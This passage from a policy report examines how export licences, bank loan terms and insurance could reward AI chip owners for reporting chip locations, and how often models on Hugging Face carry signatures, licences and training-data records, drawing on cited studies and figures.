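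Smugglers mostly want new chips, and a new chip reports no location until somebody switches it on and enrols it. The servers in the Super Micro case allegedly went to China without first being installed in Southeast Asia, so enrolling every existing data centre would not have covered them. A rule at the point of sale might have helped, by requiring the server maker to hold a second order until every machine in the first had reported from its declared address. The unnamed buyer, which placed $2.5 billion of orders in two years, would then have had to stop after the first few.

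Such a rule would have to count chips, not customers. If Megaspeed had enrolled the 86,000 processors that Nvidia catalogued, 63% of the processors it imported would have been reporting, from real data centres and with valid signatures. A tally of companies would still have counted Megaspeed as a full participant.

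## Licences, credit and insurance as rewards for reporting

A server maker that holds back a customer's second order until the chips in the first have reported their location loses sales while it waits. Licensing officials could reward reporting at less cost to themselves by approving applications sooner, banks by charging less interest, and insurers by lowering premiums. American officials have tried a few such licensing rewards, and researchers have proposed others. Banks began pressing Asian borrowers about export rules in November 2026, though mostly about who uses the chips. No insurer appears to offer any such reward.

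### What a faster licence is worth

A chip that rents for $3 an hour brings in about $2,190 a month, so an owner that waits three months for an export licence loses about $6,600 in rent per chip, before subtracting running costs. A 1% discount on a B300 would save only $690. The true loss is somewhat smaller because a chip that arrives late also retires late, but newer chips will have lowered its rent by then.

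A licence exemption costs the government almost nothing, and owners value it more when ordinary applications take longer. An agency that wants owners to report therefore has little reason to speed up everyone else's applications.

### Validated end users

A *validated end user* is a foreign buyer that BIS has vetted in advance, so that exporters can ship to it without a separate licence each time. The data-centre version, which BIS removed in November 2026, required inventory logs and twice-yearly reports in return. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added a national version with a tougher condition. According to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, applicants had to be able to verify that their chips had not left the intended country, and the rule listed delay-based location verification as one way to do this.

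*The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, predicted that the scheme would give the government more information and stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in foreign data centres. The main gap it identified was small orders by companies in third countries, which could use a separate exception.

BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so it is unknown whether data centres would have accepted the location condition. The reward would have suited companies building large sites, because they buy often enough to justify months of vetting. As in the customs programme for trusted traders, members could have accounted for a large share of the chips but a small share of the buyers.

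### Conditional export controls

In the rebuilding.tech proposal, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress suggested using the small-order exception to reward reporting. The exception let a company in most countries import up to 1,700 H100s (about $42.5 million worth), or the equivalent in other chips, each year without a licence. A smuggler could set up a shell company online for a few thousand dollars and use the exception straight away.

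Burga proposed cutting the limit to 200 chips a year in countries with a high risk of diversion. Chips with a new "High Security" certificate would keep the old limit of 1,700. To earn the certificate, a chip maker would have to show either that BIS could check regularly, such as monthly, that the chips had not moved to a banned destination, or that the chips would work much less well if misused. The protection would also have to be costly to remove. The maker would report any successful tampering, and BIS could withdraw the certificate.

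A buyer of certified chips could have 8.5 times as many chips as other buyers. But the chip maker would earn the certificate, so the scheme mainly rewards Nvidia or AMD for building the reporting feature. Every chip of a certified model would have the feature, so one that didn't report would stand out. When each owner decides whether to report, an inspector can usually learn very little from a chip that doesn't.

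The lower limit would have hindered shell companies without stopping them. A smuggler who wanted 10,000 uncertified chips would have needed 50 companies a year instead of six. Setting up 50 companies at $3,000 each would cost $150,000, which is small compared with the grey-market premium on 10,000 chips. The harder part would be inventing 50 convincing customers and keeping their paperwork consistent.

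Burga cites as precedent a 2016 change that exempted sensitive data from export restrictions if its owner encrypted it to a high standard. The large American cloud companies all adopted the standard and now advertise it. But their customers already wanted encryption because it protects them from thieves. A location check is for the government's protection, so most chip buyers would gain only the larger allowance.

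BIS might also struggle to write the conditions and test the chips, since it is short of money and staff. Burga would make the chip makers prove that their protections work, through outside evaluators and public rewards for anyone who breaks them. If no maker applied, or if the protections failed, the controls would still be no looser than before. This is a strong advantage of the proposal, because a scheme that relaxes controls in return for reports does harm when the reports are false.

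The November 2026 rule removed the small-order exception, as Holland & Knight notes, so the proposal no longer has a limit to adjust. The idea could still work as a new exemption. The rule now requires licences for five countries, four of which (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand) were on Burga's list of risky destinations. BIS could let certified chips into those four without a licence.

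The US government has already attached conditions to chip export licences for China, where Burga thought even secure chips too risky to sell. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal for certain chips with case-by-case review. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, applicants must describe the buyer's physical security and have an independent American laboratory test every shipment. Exporters accepted these terms for hundreds of thousands of H200s. The laboratory tests the chips before they leave, so the test does not show where they go afterwards.

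### The draft rule of March 2026

In early March 2026 the Commerce Department was considering a rule that would have required licences for AI chips worldwide, according to a draft reported by Alper and Nellis of Reuters. Even an installation of fewer than 1,000 chips could have needed a licence, but the buyer would have been exempt if the exporter, such as Nvidia or AMD, monitored the chips and the buyer accepted software that prevented anyone from linking them into a larger cluster.

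For larger orders, of up to 100,000 chips, the draft would have required the company's government to give assurances to Washington, as Saudi Arabia had already done. Installations of up to 200,000 could have required visits from American officials. Above that, the department was considering asking countries to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees.

A discount works only if it outweighs M, the gain from staying free to divert the chips. The software condition would reduce M itself by stopping the chips from working together. A Chinese company training a large model needs thousands of linked chips, so it would pay less for chips that could not be linked. This holds only if the software is hard to remove.

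Monitoring would have fallen to the exporter, which under current rules takes on legal risk by learning about diversion. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai correctly noted that if the United States made location verification a precondition, the requirement would also affect research institutions in Europe and Asia with no connection to smuggling. Exempting small buyers would not solve this, because shell companies that buy in small lots look much like university laboratories on paper.

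None of this took effect. On March 13, eight days after the Reuters story, a government website showed that Commerce had withdrawn the draft, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). An official called all discussion of the draft preliminary.

### Private export auditors

BIS has one export control officer for the whole of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and it makes about 1,500 checks a year on all the goods it controls. In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Onni Aarne and Grunewald propose that importers of AI chips hire private firms to do the checking. BIS would accredit the auditors, approve their plans and penalise any that failed to carry them out. Accountancy firms, inspection companies and manufacturers could apply.

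Auditors would visit data centres at random, count the servers and examine a few closely. Aarne and Grunewald estimate that 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if auditors visited larger sites more often. The inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year, or $2.50 a chip, which is 0.005% of the purchase price.

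That is about $3,000 an inspection, which seems low for sending a qualified person to a data centre that may be abroad. A higher cost would hardly affect the argument, since at $10,000 a visit inspections would cost $8.40 a chip.

The 95% figure needs more care, because it is an average over all chips, and smugglers do not choose their chips at random. Suppose that auditors pick a chip from the million at random and visit its site, and that they do this 420 times in six months. The chance that they visit a given site at least once is

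1 − (1 − the site's share of all chips)⁴²⁰.

| Chips at the site | Chance of at least one visit in six months |
|---|---|
| 200 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 34% |
| 7,000 | 95% |
| 20,000 | More than 99% |

A reseller with 200 chips could expect a visit about once every six years, while Megaspeed, with tens of thousands, could have expected many each year. Auditors could visit small sites more often, but reaching 95% for a million chips spread over 5,000 sites of 200 would take about 2,500 inspections a month, 36 times as many. At $3,000 each, those inspections would cost about $90 per chip per year. Inspections alone are therefore a good check on large neoclouds but not on shell companies. Aarne and Grunewald would leave auditors free to develop cheaper methods, which could include timed signals.

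An auditor that the importer chooses and pays also has a reason not to find problems, because a client that loses its exemption no longer needs an auditor. Accreditation and the threat of penalties counter this incentive only if BIS checks some of the auditors' work itself. Aarne and Grunewald estimate, with high uncertainty, that three people could start the programme in two to five months and that six to 14 could run it. They suggest that BIS could draw on its experience with the validated end-user scheme. BIS has since abolished the data-centre part of that scheme, and the use of auditors remains untested.

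### Whether a company could really refuse

A company can decline any of these schemes, but how much that freedom matters depends on what the company would get if it declined.

| Scheme | Reward | What refusal would bring | Tried? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National validated end users | Shipments without individual licences | Quotas or individual licences | No |
| Conditional controls | 1,700 chips a year without a licence | 200 chips a year | No |
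| March 2026 draft | No licence for under 1,000 chips | A licence application | No |
| Export auditors, as an exemption | No licence | A licence application | No |
| H200 sales to China | Case-by-case review | Presumed refusal | Since January 2026 |
| Buyers with an American parent, in five countries | No licence | A licence application | Since November 2026 |

Suppose an owner expects to make $15,000 from a chip over its life. If BIS approves 95% of ordinary applications, an exemption saves the owner an average of $750 a chip, plus the cost of the delay, and some owners might reasonably prefer to keep their sites private. At an approval rate of 50%, the exemption is worth $7,500. At 5%, it is worth $14,250, and an owner that declines it gives up nearly all of its expected profit. BIS sets the approval rate, so it can make an optional scheme nearly mandatory without changing the scheme's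 rules.

Under Burga's proposal, an agency would have created a reward by first taking something away. Companies could already buy 1,700 chips, and those that accepted certified chips would have ended up no better off than before. The design is efficient for a government with no money to spend, but it is only loosely an incentive.

A company that turns down a conditional licence breaks no law and pays no fine, and the chips it already owns stay outside the scheme. Conditions on exports therefore apply only to new chips. They are useful against smugglers, who want new chips, but nearly useless for finding the several hundred thousand chips that have probably already been smuggled.

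The only reporting-based exemption now in force for Southeast Asia is limited to companies with an American parent. The exporter must file its report by the first business day of the month after each transaction, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Malaysian-owned company cannot earn the exemption, however thoroughly it reports. For the United Arab Emirates, the exemption covers only companies that Washington has already approved. The Emirati and Saudi chip deals of 2025 also came with strict security and reporting requirements for a small group of users, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026). Governments negotiated those deals, and the companies that now have to report were at most consulted.

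### What lenders want from a chip owner

A neocloud usually borrows to buy chips and pledges them as *collateral*, which the lender may seize if the borrower stops paying. Published loan terms suggest that lenders care much more about who is renting the chips than about where the chips are.

CoreWeave, a large American neocloud, can borrow at 2.25 percentage points above the benchmark rate when one of the biggest cloud companies has contracted to use the chips. With weaker customers, it pays 4.5 to 5.5 points above the benchmark on broadly the same hardware, according to Wing VC's *How the GPU Became Collateral* (2026). Lambda, another American neocloud, recently borrowed $926 million at three points above the benchmark, and a customer with a strong credit rating also backed that loan (BCR Publishing's *Lambda closes US$926m GPU-backed term loan B at SOFR plus 300bp*).

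In 2021 lenders made large loans to bitcoin miners, secured by their mining machines. They learned the risk in 2022, when the price of bitcoin fell and the machines lost both their income and their resale value. The Energy Mag's *From MinerFi to ComputeFi* (2026) contrasts those loans with CoreWeave's $8.5 billion agreement, under which the company must meet conditions concerning the data centre, as well as show that it has ordered chips, before it can borrow.

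In a rough calculation, a lender has a $100 million loan on about 1,450 B300s, and each year there is a 0.5% chance that the borrower diverts the chips and the lender loses 60% of its money. The expected loss is $300,000 a year, or 0.3 percentage points of interest. If reports removed that risk entirely, the lender could pass on up to about $200 a chip each year to the borrower, far more than reporting costs. But the interest rate CoreWeave pays differs by 2.25 to 3.25 points depending on whether its customers are strong or weak, roughly ten times as much, so a finance director with limited time would do better to look for a stronger customer.

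No bank appears to require borrowers to report where their chips are, or to charge them less if they do. The nearest example is GPU Loans, a specialist lender that operates through a blockchain system called USD.AI. It advertises loans at 7 to 15% against chips with recorded serial numbers in audited data centres, and it promises to track the collateral. Tracking seems to be a condition of borrowing, with no separate discount, but the evidence for this is the lender's own marketing.

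Lenders may also lack the means to monitor the chips they lend against. Hydra Host's *Lender Dashboard* offers them data on whether each chip is connected, healthy and earning money, and the company describes it as the first product of its kind. Hydra Host has a commercial interest in saying so, but if the claim is right, banks that have lent billions against chips have relied on documents and occasional visits. A signed inventory from Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence could now give them better evidence for free.

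### The loans that stalled in November

The rule of November 16 gave lenders a new reason to question borrowers. The Singapore neocloud Aolani had been inviting banks to join a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips, which it would install in Malaysia and rent to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Work on the loan stopped. The Straits Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China's ByteDance* reported that bankers at five lenders discussed staying out and that some called the deal dead. Aolani said it was working with regulators and its banks to go ahead within the rule. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*, citing the Financial Times, described Aolani as losing about $500 million of credit, but "paused" is a safer description because the company and its banks are still talking.

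Other deals ran into similar trouble. NDTV's *Billions In Data Centre Deals Grind To Halt After Chip Curbs* and The Business Times' *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* describe these among others:

| Borrower | Loan | Intended users or site | What lenders did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | Up to $6.6 billion | Malaysian sites; clients include ByteDance | Some delayed while they made further checks |
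| Zankore | Up to $3.1 billion | Indonesia | Asked whether the chips could legally go there; the loan is signed but undrawn |
| Digital Halo | $372 million | Malaysia; Alibaba and others | One bank declined |
| GMI Cloud | $300 million | Thailand; Tencent | At least one fund declined |

Location reporting would have saved few of these loans. The banks feared that supplying the intended customer would be illegal or that the licence would not be granted, and a location report would not have settled either concern. Aolani's chips would have been in Malaysia, where the company said they were, and would have passed every location check.

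NDTV Profit's *Banks Put Data Center Clients Under The Microscope On AI Chips* reports that banks including Citigroup, Standard Chartered and Singapore's three big banks are pressing clients to reveal who uses their chips and to prove that they comply with the rules. Manoj Purush, of the law firm Reed Smith, told Reuters that lenders may want to see an American licence before they release money for chips. He also expects data centres to ask customers to identify the final users and report changes. If BIS ever made location reports a condition of its licences, lenders that asked for a licence would help enforce that condition without needing to understand it.

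Some contracts already carry penalties. *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Citigroup and JPMorgan added terms making Bridge responsible for following American chip rules. A breach could let the banks declare a default. Bridge had earlier sold computing capacity to Megaspeed but replaced it with another customer this year. Under proposed terms, GMI Cloud would have to repay everything early if the United States put Tencent on a restricted list (The Business Times' *‘Data centre financing may hit the brakes’*).

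A default clause affects M more than any discount does. If Bridge diverted 1,000 B300s at April's prices, it would gain about $56 million before costs but risk having to repay up to $6.6 billion at once. But the clause binds only borrowers, and a shell company that resells its servers within weeks has no use for a three-year loan, especially as the Chinese buyer may well pay in advance.

Lenders' vigilance may also fade. They are acting partly to protect themselves, because American enforcement now extends to financial institutions, as Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* warns. About a dozen bankers at Asian and European lenders told Bloomberg in mid-November that their firms had left their loan terms unchanged because American banks faced the greater risk. Nvidia has also guaranteed some customers' debts and promised to support the resale value of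 their chips, so banks with that protection lose less if the chips disappear and have less reason to track them. Lending has continued too. Asia-Pacific data centres had raised $36.9 billion in 2026 by December 2, 45% more than in 2025, according to Dealogic figures reported by The Business Times.

### What an insurer could offer

An insurer can afford a discount only if reporting reduces the claims it expects to pay. For chips, the obvious insurance to discount is theft cover. Suppose this costs 0.2% of a B300's price each year, or about $138. The 20% discount that Massachusetts insurers give for a hidden car tracker would then be worth about $28 a chip each year. That would cover the cost of reporting if many chips were enrolled, and it might persuade an owner already close to joining.

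Insurance rewards for location reporting would do nothing about diversion, because an owner who sells chips to a smuggler has no loss to claim for. Diversion harms American security policy, but the insurer doesn't pay for that harm. The insurer would gain only by catching owners who sold their chips and then reported them stolen.

Provenance records fit more naturally into insurance. A hospital that buys a medical AI model might insure against lawsuits over its mistakes. If the chance of a $5 million claim is 1% a year, the expected cost is $50,000 a year. If a full record of the base model and training data cut the chance to 0.8%, the insurer could take up to $10,000 off the annual premium. An insurer would need both percentages to calculate this discount, and nobody knows them.

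No insurer appears to offer a discount for chip location reporting or model provenance records. Most are moving away from covering AI at all. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that American state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies.

CSIS explains the retreat with a standard list of nine tests for whether a risk is insurable. The Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, found in 2025 that generative AI failed three of them and strained five. One failure is *information asymmetry*, because insurers cannot see which models a customer runs, how the customer manages them, or whether the safeguards it describes exist. As a result, careless companies are the most eager to buy cover, and any company may grow careless once it has cover. Claims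 also vary too widely to estimate a typical one. Air Canada lost 812 Canadian dollars over its chatbot's false statement, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case.

The size of the largest possible loss is another obstacle to insurance, and provenance records would help insurers limit it, apart from any role in discounts. If 10,000 policyholders each have a 1% chance of a claim this year and their risks are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims, and rarely more than 130. If all 10,000 use products built on one base model, and that model has a 1% chance of a flaw that harms everybody, the average is still 100 claims, but the insurer pays none in most years and 10,000 in a bad one. It cannot hold enough money for that. An insurer that knew the base model behind each product could limit how many policies depended on any one model, but without records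 it may not discover the overlap until the claims arrive.

A few specialists sell cover for AI, up to $25–50 million a customer. Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself, and underwriters at Beazley ask standard questions about how a company governs its AI. A provenance requirement would most likely appear among these questions, since asking for a record takes an underwriter almost no effort. There is also demand for AI cover, with more than two-thirds of the corporate insurance buyers in a Geneva Association survey saying they would pay at least 10% more for policies that explicitly cover generative AI.

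### Insurers as regulators

Some writers hope that insurers will go beyond discounts and act as a kind of private regulator. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) gives the example of commercial property, where owners facing higher premiums in disaster-prone areas fitted new roofs and negotiated better rates. Insurers can inspect a roof and have long experience of how storms damage old ones, but they can't inspect an AI model in the same way or draw on long experience of how models fail.

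*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only if insurers' efforts to make companies careful outweigh the carelessness that insurance causes. Companies often take too little care even without insurance, because they are racing competitors or could never pay for a very large accident. Insurance makes them more careless, since the insurer bears part of the loss. Insurers counter this by inspecting companies, setting conditions and charging risky customers more.

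Trout's follow-up article, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), relies most on the example of nuclear power. In the 1970s, insurers with very little data estimated about one serious incident every 400 reactor-years, which was the right order of magnitude. A government report of the time had put the rate at one in 20,000. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though the research came first.

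Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff think that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI risk in a way that makes companies safer. Experience with cyber insurance supports their view. Trout concedes that some insurers hired lawyers who kept forensic experts from sharing their findings with the hacked company, in case the findings became evidence of negligence. This made lawsuits less likely, but the company didn't learn how to prevent the next attack. Insurers that cover copyright claims might similarly prefer their customers to keep less detailed provenance records, since a lawyer bringing such a claim would ask for an honest list of training data.

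In Trout's defence, cyber insurers have since improved, and now scan customers' systems continuously and insist on basic protections. But they did so by finding facts they could check themselves, and outsiders cannot yet check a provenance record this way. Trout also finds that insurers can help much less with ordinary product faults, where customers and courts already punish carelessness, than with rare catastrophes. Most of what a provenance record would reveal concerns ordinary faults and licences.

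Insurance changes behaviour most where a company cannot operate without it. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all large oil terminals refuse ships without such cover, and Iran's exports collapsed. CSIS cites the case as an example of insurers' power. Chip lenders could apply similar pressure by requiring borrowers to insure their chips, if insurers then refused to cover any chip that did not report its location. But diversion costs insurers nothing, so they would have no commercial reason to refuse, whereas in the tanker case governments gave them a reason.

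## How many published AI models carry records of their origin

An insurer can limit how many of its policies depend on one base model only if the insured products' records name that model. Anyone can search Hugging Face, the main website for sharing openly published models, and count the models that carry records, whereas outsiders can't count the chips that report their location. Publishers on Hugging Face can add a *model card*, a page that describes the model, and tags that name its base model, licence and training data, but they can also leave all of this blank.

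In August 2025 about three in ten models on the site named a base model, and about one in 14 named any training data. Publishers signed fewer than one in a thousand changes to their models in 2023, which seems to be the last year anyone counted signatures.

### Signing in four software registries

A software registry is a public site where programmers publish code for others to download and build on. In *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024) compared Maven Central (for Java programs), PyPI (for Python programs), Docker Hub (for ready-to-run software images) and Hugging Face. They kept projects with at least five versions between 2015 and 2023, which left 128,338 models on Hugging Face, and checked whether each item was signed and whether the signature was valid.

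| Registry | Its policy on signing | Items signed in 2023 | Signatures that were valid | Items with a valid signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Required since 2005 | 97.1% | 72.9% | 71% |
| Docker Hub | Optional, with its own signing tool | 1.0% | 100% | 1.0% |
| PyPI | Discouraged from 2018, ended in May 2023 | 0.2% | 48.4% | 0.1% |
| Hugging Face | None stated | 0.1% | 23.9% | 0.015% |

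Publishers made 2.02 million changes to models on Hugging Face in 2023. They signed about 1,240 of those changes, and only 296 of the signatures were valid, or one for about every 6,800 changes.

The registries' own rules made the biggest difference. Maven Central is the only registry that requires signatures and the only one where most publishers sign. In March 2018, PyPI removed the parts of its website that encouraged signing, and its signing rate fell. In September 2019, Docker Hub began showing users more information about each image, and signing rose there soon afterwards but not on the other registries.

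Signing tools affected the quality of signatures more than their number. Docker Hub's tool checks each signature when creating it, so every signature on the site was valid. However, publishers signed only 1% of images.

News of attacks had no measurable effect on signing rates. Intruders broke into Docker Hub in April 2019, and more than 100,000 users had to secure their accounts, but signing there did not rise appreciably until after the website changed. The SolarWinds attack of December 2020, in which hackers hid malicious code in a supplier's software update, had no clear effect on signing at any registry, and neither did the government orders and guidance that followed. The theory of disclosure assumes that buyers penalize sellers who withhold information. If software users had begun to avoid unsigned packages after SolarWinds, publishers would have had a reason to sign, but the signing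 rates suggest that few users did.

These comparisons are not controlled experiments. The test that linked PyPI's 2018 change to a fall in signing also showed a significant change on Docker Hub, where nothing relevant had happened, so ordinary variation sometimes produces a significant result. The gap between 97% on Maven Central and 1% or less elsewhere is too large for ordinary variation to explain.

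Maven Central's rule is a condition set by a supplier, like Nvidia's requirement that foreign neoclouds install its software. Java programmers who want to reach the usual audience have few other places to publish. Schorlemmer and colleagues saw no sign that the rule had made Maven Central less popular, and recommended that other registries copy it. Hugging Face might find this harder because many of its publishers are researchers. Schorlemmer and colleagues note that researchers have little incentive to follow secure engineering practices, and a rule could lead some of them to stop uploading.

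Publishers who had signed once were much more likely to sign again. On Hugging Face, the chance that a change carried a signature was 0.07% overall but 15.1% once an earlier change to the same model had one. On Docker Hub, the figures were 2.5% and 88.3%. Schorlemmer and colleagues take this as evidence that the main obstacle is getting started. But the few people who sign may be those who care about security and would have kept signing regardless of the effort. If getting started is the main obstacle, a one-off reward or a free set-up service might bring in more publishers than a permanent discount.

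### Signing models since 2025

In 2023, Hugging Face publishers could sign individual changes to a model, much as programmers do for code, but the same model could also contain unsigned changes. A newer tool signs the whole model at once. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), who work at Google, Nvidia and the security firm HiddenLayer, announced it in April 2025 in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* for the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. A written specification followed in June, and the same four people described it in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*.

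The signature sits in a separate file, so publishers don't have to repackage the model. According to OpenSSF (2025), they can sign with a company's existing certificates, with their own key, or with no long-lived key through a service called Sigstore. The last option addresses a common cause of invalid signatures. Over 99% of the invalid signatures on Maven Central and PyPI in 2023 failed because of the signer's key, which had usually expired, gone missing or been revoked.

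Nvidia and Google have adopted the standard. Nvidia signs every version of the models in its NGC catalogue as part of publishing them. OpenSSF reports that it has also built signing into Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, where a prototype signs models automatically when their authors upload them.

Nobody seems to have published a count of signed models in either catalogue or repeated the 2023 count on Hugging Face. Nvidia's practice shows that a large company will sign its own products when it also runs the catalogue and helped write the standard. It is weak evidence of whether the hundreds of thousands of individuals who adapt other people's models will sign theirs.

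Automatic signing could matter more. GitHub, the largest site for sharing program code, already signs any change a user makes through its web page. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) reports correct signatures on 33% of a sample of 869,437 changes, and on 9.65% when changes made by bots or through the web page are excluded. Nearly nine in ten of the correct signatures therefore came from changes in which a person probably made no decision to sign. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) reports that 17.59% of the 5.87 billion changes in a much larger collection of public code were signed.

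Even the 9.65% is about 650 times the share of correctly signed changes on Hugging Face in 2023, though the two sites use the same technique. The years and samples differ, but not enough to explain so large a gap. Part of the reason may be that software companies often require their programmers to sign, while few people who upload a model have an employer or customer who asks them to.

When a site signs models on its publishers' behalf, users get a weaker guarantee than when publishers sign their own models, because users cannot use the site's signature to detect changes the site made. Most users would probably accept this if the alternative were no signatures.

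### Base models, licences and training data

On August 8, 2025, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues collected the tags of every public model on Hugging Face for *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026). Of the 1,922,385 models, 29.6% were tagged with a base model and 7.1% with a dataset.

The first figure understates how often publishers name a base model when there is one, because it also counts models trained from scratch. If 20% of the models were trained from scratch, the rate among the rest would be 37%. If half were, it would be 59%. Nobody knows the true share trained from scratch, and a blank field looks the same whether the publisher had no base model to report or chose not to report one.

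Two studies disagree on how many models have a model card. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) found cards for 67% of 1.86 million models. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reported that over 60% of models had none. The two studies may have defined a card differently. Laufer and colleagues counted cards as short as 11 characters, and a stricter count might have excluded many of them.

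Results also depend heavily on which models a study includes. An earlier study of 159,000 models, summarised in *When Models Meet Users* (2026), found that 14% disclosed training datasets and 32% specified a licence. Two other studies looked at models that people actually use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) covered the 200 most downloaded models of each week from June 2020 to August 2025, a total of 2,875 models and about half of all downloads. Paid, trained annotators looked up what each publisher had disclosed. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) started with 2,942,466 models and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads.

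| Study | Models covered | Disclose training data | Give a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier study in *When Models Meet Users* | 159,000 | 14% | 32% |
| Jewitt and colleagues | All 1.92 million, August 2025 | 7.1% | Not comparable |
| Longpre and colleagues | Most downloaded, weighted by downloads, 2025 | 42.7% | 68.8% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 with over 100 downloads, 2026 | 39.4% | 73.1% |

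Only 3.3% of the models in Erfan and colleagues' snapshot had more than 100 downloads, presumably per month, since Hugging Face publishes download figures for the past 30 days. Figures for all models therefore mostly reflect how people document models that hardly anyone uses. The last two rows are more useful to a hospital choosing a model. In those rows, about four in ten models disclose some training data and about seven in ten give a licence.

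A model can also have a licence tag without including the licence itself. Jewitt and colleagues checked 4,077 models whose tags named one of three common permissive licences, which let anyone reuse the work if they pass on the licence text and the copyright notice. Only 4.2% of the models included the licence text, and 3.2% had both the text and a notice. Among 16,408 programs on GitHub that used such models, 74.2% had both. GitHub users have long been in the habit of putting a licence file in every project, while publishers on Hugging Face mostly just fill in the tag.

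### How records thin out along a family tree

Laufer and colleagues used the base-model tags to draw family trees that link each model to the one its publisher adapted. A tree for one of IBM's Granite models had 147 members over five generations. The trees show how much of a record is kept when someone adapts a model.

When a publisher adapts an existing model, the original model's card (its documentation page) is on average about twice as long as the adapted model's. About 30% of the adapted models' cards contain wording that shows software wrote them. Laufer and colleagues found this wording in the cards of models that publishers had trained further or extended with add-ons, but not in those of merged or compressed models. They infer that only some adaptation software writes a card automatically.

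Licences also change between parent and child models. Of 320,065 parent-child links, 14.98% (about 48,000) joined models with different licences, most often a restrictive licence on the parent and a looser one on the child. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on an adapted version to include the same agreement, yet the two most common replacements contain none of its restrictions on use. Some publishers who replaced it may have had permission, and others may never have read the terms. Laufer and colleagues conclude that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal action.

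Jewitt and colleagues found that only 27.59% of models kept a dataset's copyright notice when the dataset had a complete one, and 5.75% of programs kept a model's notice. A publisher gains little by passing on someone else's notice, and the person whose notice is dropped rarely finds out.

Missing labels hide a large part of models' family trees. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) studied 317,133 language models in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* and found that publishers had left more than half of the licence and adaptation method fields empty. They then trained a program to guess the missing entries from the settings file that each model needs to run. Adapting a model leaves traces in this file. For instance, a model trained further for a specific task often loses settings for general text generation and gains settings for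 that task.

Adding the program's guesses raised the number of chains that Ajibode and colleagues could trace by method from 31,795 to 131,788, so publishers' own labels had revealed only about a quarter of them. Further training was the step publishers most often left unlabelled. These figures are estimates, and they cover only links that publishers had already declared. The program can work out that a child model came from its declared parent through further training, but it can't label a link if the publisher never named the parent.

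### Whether disclosure is rising

The counts above differ too much in method to show a trend. Only Longpre and colleagues applied one method over several years. Their percentages are shares of downloads, so a model with a million downloads counts a thousand times as much as one with a thousand downloads.

| Share of downloads | 2022 and earlier | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
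| Training data disclosed and available | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| Training data not disclosed | 9.8% | 23.4% | 31.6% | 43.1% |
| No licence documented | 17.3% | 29.5% | 27.7% | 31.2% |

By this measure, disclosure of training data has halved. In 2022, users could usually find out what data a popular model was trained on, but by 2025 they usually could not.

Part of the fall reflects a change in what people download. In 2022 the popular models were mostly small programs for classifying or searching text, and companies' models received 69% of downloads. By 2025 the company share was 37%, unaffiliated individuals had 39%, and the average downloaded model had grown from 215 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to 20.8 billion. Large models that generate text are worth more money, and Longpre and colleagues suggest that the incentive to restrict access grows with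 a model's commercial value. A publisher's gain from staying free to hide its training data, M in the earlier condition, also grows with that value. The table doesn't show how much of the fall came from publishers disclosing less and how much from downloads shifting to publishers who already disclosed little.

The series ends in August 2025, when the European Union's requirement to summarise training data took effect. It therefore shows what publishers disclosed when almost none of them had to. Finding out what the requirement has changed would take another two or three years of the same measurements.

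### Parts lists for AI models

Software companies use a *bill of materials*, a machine-readable list of the components in a program, to find out quickly whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. An AI bill of materials is a similar list for a model, covering its base model, datasets, licence and known limitations. CycloneDX and SPDX, two established formats for software bills of materials, have added fields for AI.

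Erfan and colleagues studied how complete such lists would be. They generated the lists themselves with a free tool from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. The tool reads a model's page on Hugging Face and fills in whatever it can find. Nobody seems to have counted how many publishers attach a list of their own.

The tool scores each list out of 100. The average was 54.3, the lowest 46.6 and the highest 68.7. These scores flatter the publishers. A fifth of the marks go to fields such as the format's name and a serial number, which the tool fills in itself, so even a nearly blank page gets almost half marks. The individual fields are more informative:

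- 73.1% of the lists had a licence and 39.4% had datasets;
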